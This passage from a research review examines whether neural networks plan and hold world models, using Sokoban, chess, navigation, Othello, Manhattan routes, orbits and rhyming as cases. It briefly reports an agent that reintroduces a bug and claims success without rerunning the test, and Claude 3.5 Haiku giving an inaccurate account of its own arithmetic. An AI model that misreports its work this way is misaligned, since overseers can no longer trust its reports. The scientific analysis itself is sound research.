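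The best probes trained on the network's activity at a single square scored about 0.93 for boxes and 0.86 for the agent's own movement. Probes trained on the contents of the square instead scored 0.25 and 0.23. Expanding the input to a 3 × 3 patch raised the scores of the board probes to 0.52 and 0.46, but those of the network probes only to 0.95 and 0.90. The network therefore seems to store what will happen on a square at that square.

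The method can also provide evidence against a hypothesis, such as the idea that the agent stores its plan as a simple list of moves ("left, left, up"). Bush and colleagues trained probes on a whole layer to predict the agent's action a given number of steps ahead, and these probes did only slightly better than probes trained on the board. The network could still store such a list in a form that these probes cannot read.

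### Watching the plan form and changing it

The outputs of the single-square probes, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and found that the arrows then better predicted its later behaviour. In one level, the agent first planned to push a box down a short corridor, which would have blocked its way to the other side of the box. Within a few ticks, a longer, workable route replaced this plan. The arrows also changed when walls appeared or disappeared partway through a level. These examples suggest that the agent evaluates its plans, but they come from levels that Bush and colleagues designed to make the plans easy to see.

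To test whether the agent uses the plan, they built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. The experimenters added the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. If g is the list of 32 numbers for a square and w is the probe's list of weights for an answer, the intervention replaces g with g + w. The probe's score for that answer becomes

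w·(g + w) = w·g + |w|²,

so it always rises. Nothing in the arithmetic guarantees that the agent will change its route.

The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route, in 200 levels of each kind. As a control, the experimenters added random patterns of similar size.

| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's walking route, learned patterns | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
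| Agent's walking route, random patterns | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, learned patterns | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random patterns | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The results for walking, and for boxes in the third layer, are strong evidence that the agent uses the plan. The result for boxes in the first layer is much weaker evidence, because random patterns worked more than half as often.

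Bush and colleagues also tested copies of the agent saved during training. The copies began to benefit reliably from extra time only once probes could decode the plan well, as we would expect if the agent uses that time to improve the plan.

### How the network builds its plan

The arrows seem to grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often along several routes at once. Computer scientists call this *bidirectional search*, and it can greatly reduce the number of sequences to search. With three options at each step, there are 3¹⁰ (59,049) sequences of ten steps. Searching five steps from each end involves only 2 × 3⁵ (486), although the two halves still have to meet.

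Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied a similar network and could predict its actions about 50 steps ahead from its internal plan. They also noticed that it sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, a habit that gave it more time to compute and that training had rewarded.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) then traced much of the algorithm in the network's weights. Each layer has 32 numbers for every square of the board, and a *channel* is one of those numbers taken across the whole board. The paper inspected all 96 of the network's channels and found that 59 carry the plan. A "box right" channel, for example, has a high value wherever the network plans to push a box right.

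The plan begins with high values beside the boxes and targets. The weights between channels then extend it one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The route turns mainly when it cannot continue straight. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it so that another can form. If two routes compete for a square, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

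The weights that extend the plan mark the square a push would lead to, so Taufeeque and colleagues describe them as part of a learned transition model. The network stores this model in its weights and the plan in its changing activity. The team found the same kinds of weights in four other networks trained separately.

Tracing the algorithm also showed why the agent prefers short routes. Each step had a small penalty in training, but the plan does not seem to record how long a route is. The agent usually takes the shorter route because its two ends meet sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two paths. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but they also got it to solve a 40 × 40 level by making the plan-extending weights 1.4 times as strong.

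### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a separate program that searches possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network alone. The network proposes a move from a position in a single pass, so it cannot try out moves on a board.

Jenner and colleagues chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version could not. For each puzzle, they made a slightly different position, for example by removing a piece. They then copied the network's activity for one square in the altered position into its processing of the original, a technique called *activation patching*. The square where the player's second move would land (the third move, counting the opponent's reply) was unusually important. Patching it could cut the probability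 of the correct first move from, say, 50% to 13%. They also found a connection that carries information from this square back to the square of the first move. A probe identified the square of the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

Some of the network's activity represents a move that nobody has made, and that activity affects its choice. The network would still look purely reactive in a behavioural test of memory, because it keeps nothing from one position to the next and its current input determines what it does.

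As Jenner and colleagues explain, this network learned by imitating the results of searches that an earlier version of Leela had made, so its look-ahead is not evidence that rewards alone lead to look-ahead. They tested only one line of play in each puzzle. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that the network considers several lines and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, but that its look-ahead depends heavily on the position.

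Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that the network sometimes computes the right move and then plays another. They calculated which move it would choose at each layer if later layers added nothing. In 8,648 puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some layer but not at the last. The same patching and probing tests showed look-ahead working much as usual in these puzzles. In 97% of them, the part of the network that estimates who is winning rated the position after the correct move more highly.

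The later layers tended to favour safe moves, but most of these puzzles required a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way, but failed some it had previously solved. A wrong move is therefore poor evidence that a network cannot look ahead, and we cannot predict what it will play just by finding look-ahead inside it.

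### Finding the way without sight

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to cross simulated houses to a point such as "5 m north and 2 m west of the start". The agents could sense only their own movement and found walls only by bumping into them. They reached the goal in 95.1% of trials in houses they had never visited. Agents without memory almost always failed, while those with memory did better the further back it reached, up to about 1,000 steps.

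The agents scored 62.9% on a measure that combines success with how close each path came to the shortest one. Wijmans and colleagues then copied an agent's memory at the end of a journey into a second agent and gave the second agent the same journey. It took shortcuts and scored 85%. Second agents that started with an empty memory scored about 13 points lower, and this difference is a fairer measure of the memory's contribution than the gap between the first and second agents. The memory was equally useful for the return journey, which suggests that it was more than a list of turns.

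However, the second agent had been trained with transplanted memories, so it had learned to read them. Like an elaborate probe, it shows that the memory contains information about the layout, but not that the first agent used that information to find shortcuts.

A separate network drew a floor plan from the agent's memory that overlapped the real one by 32.5%, compared with 12.5% when it used an untrained agent's memory. The researchers found no conclusive evidence of such maps in agents that could see. They suggest that sight makes simpler solutions possible. An agent that trained in only one house, with fixed coordinates, memorised the shortest paths and failed completely in new houses. The same kind of reinforcement learning can therefore produce map-like memories or memorised paths, depending on what the task requires.

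### How far to trust probes and interventions

A large enough probe could itself compute a Sokoban plan from the positions of the walls and boxes. Bush and colleagues limited this risk by using probes with only 160 weights and comparing them with probes that read the board. Jenner and colleagues' comparison with an untrained network serves the same purpose. The blind agents' floor plans are weaker evidence. If an agent had followed one wall, the drawing network often added another parallel to it, as in a corridor, so some of the map came from what that network had learned about houses. Richens and colleagues note that, more generally, when researchers train a probe on known answers, it can be unclear whether the model is in the agent, the probe or both together.

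Probes can also pick up activity that merely accompanies the plan. When Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change the agent's next action, they succeeded 53% of the time by altering the channels for its own movement, but only 21% of the time by using a probe's pattern. For box movements, the two methods had similar success rates, 86% and 83%.

Interventions have a different weakness, which is that an added pattern may put the network into a state it never reaches in play, where its behaviour may reveal little about how it normally works. Patching reduces this problem by using activity from a real position, although the combination of patched and existing activity may still never occur in play. Taufeeque and colleagues erased what a channel had stored and let the network recalculate its value from the current board, which kept the activity closer to normal. Erasing the plan channels cut the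 share of levels solved by about 58%, compared with about 11% for the other channels. In Bush and colleagues' experiment, the best evidence that the intervention avoided this problem is that the agent completed whole levels by the predicted route, which a disrupted network would rarely do.

Richens and colleagues also warn that evidence from interventions can be circular. An experimenter might change the activity thought to represent a wall and expect the agent to act sensibly for a board with that wall. Expecting this after every such change assumes that the agent can cope with changes in how its world works. By Richens and Everitt's theorem, such an agent must already have a causal model, which is what the experimenter wanted to show.

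The warning applies to anyone who assumes that behaviour will follow the altered state. Bush and colleagues tested this, and in about a fifth of the box levels the behaviour did not follow, even with the best layer. Their reasoning would become circular only if they counted every success as proof of a plan and blamed every failure on a bad probe.

The findings may also depend on the game. Sokoban is played on a grid, and Guez's design gives each square its own place in the network, which makes it easy to lay out a plan as a map. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in a network with a different design, and preliminary evidence in a simplified version of Pac-Man. They say it is still unknown whether an ordinary agent can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

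### Is the Sokoban plan a representation?

The plan meets most of the philosophers' criteria, and does better than the frog's prey detector.

| Criterion | Does the plan meet it? |
|---|---|
| Carries information that the system uses (Bechtel) | Yes; changing the plan changes the route |
| Stands in for something absent, within a general scheme (Haugeland) | Yes; the pushes are in the future, and each square can have any of five answers |
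| Meets the four conditions for structural representation | Probably; the weights use the relation between neighbouring squares, but the evidence of error detection comes mainly from selected examples |
| Serves many behaviours (Sterelny) | Doubtful; its function seems to be to control movement in one game |
| Explains how the system robustly succeeds (Shea's 2018 book) | Yes; training stabilised the behaviour, and the plan's match with the board explains why it works |
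| Can bring about one outcome through different behaviours (Ward) | Probably; the agent must walk different ways to make the same push from different starting places |

Marstaller and colleagues' measure, R, does not detect this plan, because the agent always sees the whole board and its internal state can add no information about where the boxes and walls are. The plan is useful because it makes the consequences of that layout available when the agent has to move.

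It is less clear whether the plan is a prediction or an instruction. An arrow pointing right might mean that a box will go right, or that the agent should push it right. The interventions favour instruction, since the agent moved boxes the way the altered arrows pointed. If the arrows were only predictions, altering them would just have made them wrong, as it would a weather forecast.

The "never" pattern could still be descriptive. Walls put negative values into the plan in Taufeeque and colleagues' network, so adding "never" to a route might make the agent treat it as blocked. An experimenter could test this by adding the "never" pattern for boxes to squares that the agent would normally walk across. The agent should walk around those squares if the pattern works like a wall, and straight across them if it only directs the agent not to push boxes there.

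## Do language models act on a model of the world or on many local rules?

Unlike the Sokoban agent, which always sees the whole board, a language model sees only text. It learns to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. The text may describe a world, such as a board or a city. A language model that continues the text correctly may be keeping track of that world, or it may have learned many rules about which tokens tend to follow which.

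### The board inside Othello-GPT

Othello is a convenient test because each move flips some of the opponent's discs, so a list of moves does not directly show who holds which square. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained probes to tell from Othello-GPT's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares, only slightly better than on an untrained network. Probes with one extra layer misclassified as few as 1.7%, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

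They then altered the network's activity until the probe reported a change to one square, and let the network continue. If it was using its record of the board, it should now predict the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Its predictions averaged 0.12 errors per case, counting both missed legal moves and predicted illegal ones, whereas its original predictions would have averaged 2.68. The method worked just as well on 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, which is hard to explain by memory of past games.

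The linear probes had failed because they were trained to label each disc as black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that the network instead records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, so a disc that stays black switches between "mine" and "yours" at every turn. Linear probes worked with these labels, and adding a vector to the network's activity was enough to control its moves.

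### How the network works out the board

In 2024, researchers who traced how Othello-GPT computes its record of the board found what looked like many separate rules. For example, if someone has just played on A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron makes the record more likely to mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule applies only to those squares, and it is sometimes wrong, but later layers then correct it. Other neurons respond to arrangements of discs that make a particular move legal. There are 1,036 such arrangements, and neurons in just three layers identified about three-quarters of them almost perfectly.

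The researchers' best guess was that the network uses a "bag of heuristics", though they could not rule out that it also has a compact general method. A bag of heuristics is compatible with a world model, although people sometimes treat the two as opposites, because hundreds of crude rules can together produce a record of the board. The rules explain how the network works out that record, and Li and colleagues' interventions show that the network uses it.

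The network's design may force it to work out the board from the list of moves every time. Information passes only from earlier layers to later ones, so once the network has worked out one position, its early layers cannot use that position as a starting point for the next. The network may lack a general rule for how any move changes any board, which a world model in the strict sense would provide.

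### Good directions from an impossible map

A high rate of legal moves is weaker evidence of a world model than it looks. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, without keeping track of the game, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

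"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" describes networks trained on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, based on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network learned from the shortest routes between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides, and another learned from random routes. For new pairs of places, 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible.

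To test whether the networks had a coherent map, Vafa and colleagues chose two routes to the same intersection, with the same destination still ahead. Anyone with a map would know the same onward routes are possible after both. They also forced the networks to take detours by replacing some of their turns with other valid ones.

| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random wandering |
|---|---|---|
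| Next turn is valid | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Allows the same onward routes from the same place | 10% | 50% |
| Completes a valid route, no detours | 99% | 99% |
| The same, with a 10% chance of a detour at each turn | 8% | 100% |
| The same, with a 50% chance | 0% | 97% |

They also tried to draw the map that the second network's routes implied. It needed flyovers and streets running in impossible directions. Occasional slips alone don't explain this, because a map drawn from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate was much closer to the real one.

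Vafa and colleagues argue that incoherent maps make the networks fragile, yet the network that implied those flyovers handled detours very well. The test of onward routes is also strict, since a network fails if it allows even one continuation after one route but not the other. The first network's trouble with detours may have a simpler explanation, which is that it was trained only on shortest routes, and a route with a detour usually isn't one.

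The version of Othello-GPT trained on random legal games did well on the same tests, even when the experimenters forced moves on it. The version trained on championship games did badly, although about 95% of its moves were legal in ordinary play. Championship games leave out most of the positions a network would need to see to learn how the whole game works, because good players avoid them.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

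Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested what a network carries over to a new task. They trained one on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, until its predictions were almost exact. Then they trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, that force is

F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should have needed few examples.

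The model predicted forces poorly. Vafa and colleagues searched for formulas that fitted its predictions in five sets of solar systems and got a different formula for each set. Three of the formulas did not include the distance to the sun. A comparison model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

They found something similar in Othello. Networks that had learned to predict moves tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. When a network had to reproduce the whole board, it often got some discs wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. This is compatible with the earlier interventions, which tested whether Othello-GPT uses its record of the board to predict moves. A network can use that record for one task without drawing on it when it learns another.

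*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure with orbits to how the network received its data. The 2025 study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own arbitrary code, so the network had to learn which intervals were next to each other, and learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

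What the new networks learned depended on how many past positions they could use. With 100, a probe could read the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly, but the force less well. With only the last two, the probe could read the force better than the shape. Liu and colleagues call the first a Keplerian model, after the astronomer who found that planets move in ellipses, and the second a Newtonian one. The Keplerian networks made better long-range predictions.

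The second result is less surprising than it sounds, because a network that predicts a planet's next position well from its last two must compute something very like the force on it. Suppose the last two positions along one axis were 10 and 12. With no force on the planet, the next would be 14. If it is 13.5, the 0.5 difference is due to the sun's pull. Liu and colleagues also relied on probes, which cannot show how a network uses either quantity.

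Still, their result weakens the inference that a network without a Newtonian model has only local rules. A network that fits an ellipse has an internal model of the orbit, though it is the wrong model for finding the force.

### Planning a rhyme

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the rhyming couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that activity associated with "rabbit" and "habit" had appeared at the end of the first line, before the model wrote any of the second. When they suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

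They then injected the activity for "rabbit" or "green" at the same point in 25 other poems. In 70% of cases, the next line ended with the injected word, and the model could rearrange the whole line to lead up to it. However, they found activity for a planned word in only about half the poems they studied.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count a model as planning only if it has an internal state that causes it to produce a later word (*forward planning*) and to choose earlier words that prepare for it (*backward planning*). They argue that being able to decode the later word is not evidence of planning, because a probe could also predict the later outputs of a program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on without planning.

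One simple test of whether a language model plans ahead is the choice between "a" and "an". To describe someone who handles financial records as "an accountant", a model has to choose the noun before the article. In the Qwen-3 family of open models, the smallest always chose "a", while the version with 14 billion parameters (adjustable weights) usually got "an" right. Suppressing the larger model's activity for words like "accountant" made it worse at choosing "an".

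With rhymes, by contrast, the 14-billion-parameter model planned forward but did hardly any backward planning. When Hanna and Ameisen changed its activity for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line, it switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words it wrote before the rhyme did not make the new rhyme any easier to reach than its original words did.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found an even larger gap between what can be decoded from a model and what the model uses. At the end of the first line, they could decode the coming rhyme in three families of open models, more easily in larger ones. But changing the activity at that point had a substantial effect in only one model, Gemma-3-27B. The others kept relying on the word they had to rhyme with, which was still available in the text, much as Brooks's robots relied on sensing the room.

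*What's the plan?* (2026) reports more widespread planning, in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It counts backward planning as successful if the intermediate words make the planned word more likely. The results may differ partly because researchers measure planning in different ways.

The models in these 2026 studies are much less capable than the best models of late 2026. Since Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increases with model size, the results probably understate how much the best models plan. The kind of training may matter too. In ordinary training, a model that wrongly predicts "a" still gets the correct "an" from the training text before it predicts the noun. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own mistakes, so planning helps it more.

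### Notes that an agent writes for itself

A *language agent* is a language model in a loop. A program carries out the actions the model writes, such as running code or searching the web, and adds the results to the text the model reads next. The model also writes out its reasoning and may keep notes in a file.

These texts matter because the network on its own has no lasting memory of a task. It carries nothing from one token to the next that it couldn't recompute from the text so far. An agent that writes "the key is in the drawer" and reads it an hour later is, like the wall-hugging robot, putting information where it will find it again.

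*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) gives the example of an agent without a good record of this kind. The agent has to repair a program that fails a test. It changes a "<" to "<=", finds a new failure, edits the file again and accidentally restores the "<". Then it reports success without rerunning the test.

The agent could have avoided this by reading the file, using the world as its own model. It could also have kept a note saying "I changed < to <=", which would have become false after the second edit while still guiding what the agent did next. Such a note has a good claim to be a representation because it stands for something other than itself and can be wrong about it. The program file was the thing the agent was working on, and it cannot be wrong about its own contents.

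Whether the note is internal depends on what we count as the agent. It is external, like a shopping list, if the agent is only the network, but internal if the agent is the whole loop. Upreti and colleagues take the second view. They include in an agent's world model any record it can use to choose, check or revise its actions, and observe that current agents have such records scattered across prompts, network weights, databases and tools. This definition is useful to an engineer who wants to know why an agent failed, but we can't use it to determine whether the network contains a model of its own, because a simple network with excellent notes could do as well on many tasks as a network that has one.

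Written text also differs from a fly's bump of activity in that anyone who knows the language can read it, but the text may not mean to the network what it means to us. In Anthropic's 2025 study, for example, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining two calculations, one of the approximate size of the answer and one of its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

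That explanation came after the answer, so it could not have helped produce the answer. When notes come before an action, an experimenter can edit them to test whether the agent uses them. If the experimenter changes "drawer" to "cupboard", the agent should look in the cupboard. After a rewording that keeps the original meaning, it should still go to the drawer. An agent that passes both tests is using the note's meaning, not just a quirk of its wording.

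### Different meanings of "world model"

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) calls the meaning of "world model" surprisingly ambiguous. Researchers apply the term to video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict the effects of actions, and some would say that even a policy implicitly contains a world model. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) defines it as a mapping of a world, ideally one that preserves structure (a homomorphism). Othello-GPT has a world model by some of these definitions but not clearly by others.

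| Source | What it takes to have a world model | Does Othello-GPT have one? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu | A learned representation of some aspect of an environment that supports understanding, prediction or decisions | Yes |
| *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* | A mapping of a world, ideally one that preserves its structure | Yes, though perhaps not an ideal one |
| Richens and colleagues | Estimates of what follows from each action in each state | Unclear; it records the board, but perhaps without a general rule for how moves change it |
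| Vafa and colleagues (2025) | A tendency to learn new tasks in terms of the world's true states | Only weakly |
| Upreti and colleagues | A maintained record that an agent can use to choose, check or revise its actions | Hardly; it works out the board again at each move |

This looseness affects experiments as well as definitions. Upreti and colleagues call an agent's behaviour model-free if it repeats a failed action, and model-based if it recognises the type of error and changes strategy. But an agent could meet the second criterion by following a fixed rule, such as "after a permission error, use the other tool". The two-step task had the same weakness until experimenters began reversing the routes.

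### Philosophers on what the network represents

Written words get their meaning from the people who use them. Philosophers call this *derived* content. According to Sprevak and Fallon, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that a language model's internal representations also have *intrinsic* content, which does not depend on outside interpreters, and that the model needs no body or senses to have it. Coelho Mollo and Millière recall on the Brains Blog that they first circulated the paper in April 2023.

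Othello-GPT gives this view some support. Its record of the board controlled its predictions before anyone had built a probe to interpret it, and training presumably preserved the record because it matched the boards. That seems enough for the record to have content by the standard in Shea's 2018 book. Its exact content is harder to determine. The record might mean "this disc is mine", or it might only group together boards that allow the same moves, which is all that training rewarded. Millikan and Neander have a similar disagreement about the frog's signal.

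Colin Klein accepts that language models can represent complex structures, such as causal relations, but argues that the format they use is remarkably simple compared with ours. A simple format can represent a complex structure, as when a plain list of parents and children describes a whole family tree. The linear code for Othello discs fits Klein's view. Fintan Mallory warns against looking for a single format or a single kind of representing component. Mallory thinks single neurons, patterns of activity and regions in the space of possible activity could all be representations, and that some could be map-like while others are more like symbols. A researcher who finds no map in one place should therefore not be quick to conclude that the network has none.

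Patrick Butlin asks whether language models also represent their own internal states. Such representations might explain how models can describe what they are doing. Butlin thinks there is some evidence for them, but that it is inconclusive. Claude's false account of how it added 36 and 59 shows that a fluent description isn't enough to establish that a model represents its own states.

Nina Poth and Annika Schuster question whether any of this bears on the older dispute about minds. They argue that AI researchers have a fundamentally different concept of representation from cognitive scientists, with different assumptions about content, error and use. The warning is fair, because engineers often call any learned pattern of activity a representation, whether or not the network uses it. But a particular state can still meet the cognitive scientists' stricter standard. When Li and colleagues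 changed one square in Othello-GPT's internal record of the board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board and sometimes illegal in the actual game. A cognitive scientist who saw an animal do the equivalent would probably say that it was misrepresenting the board.
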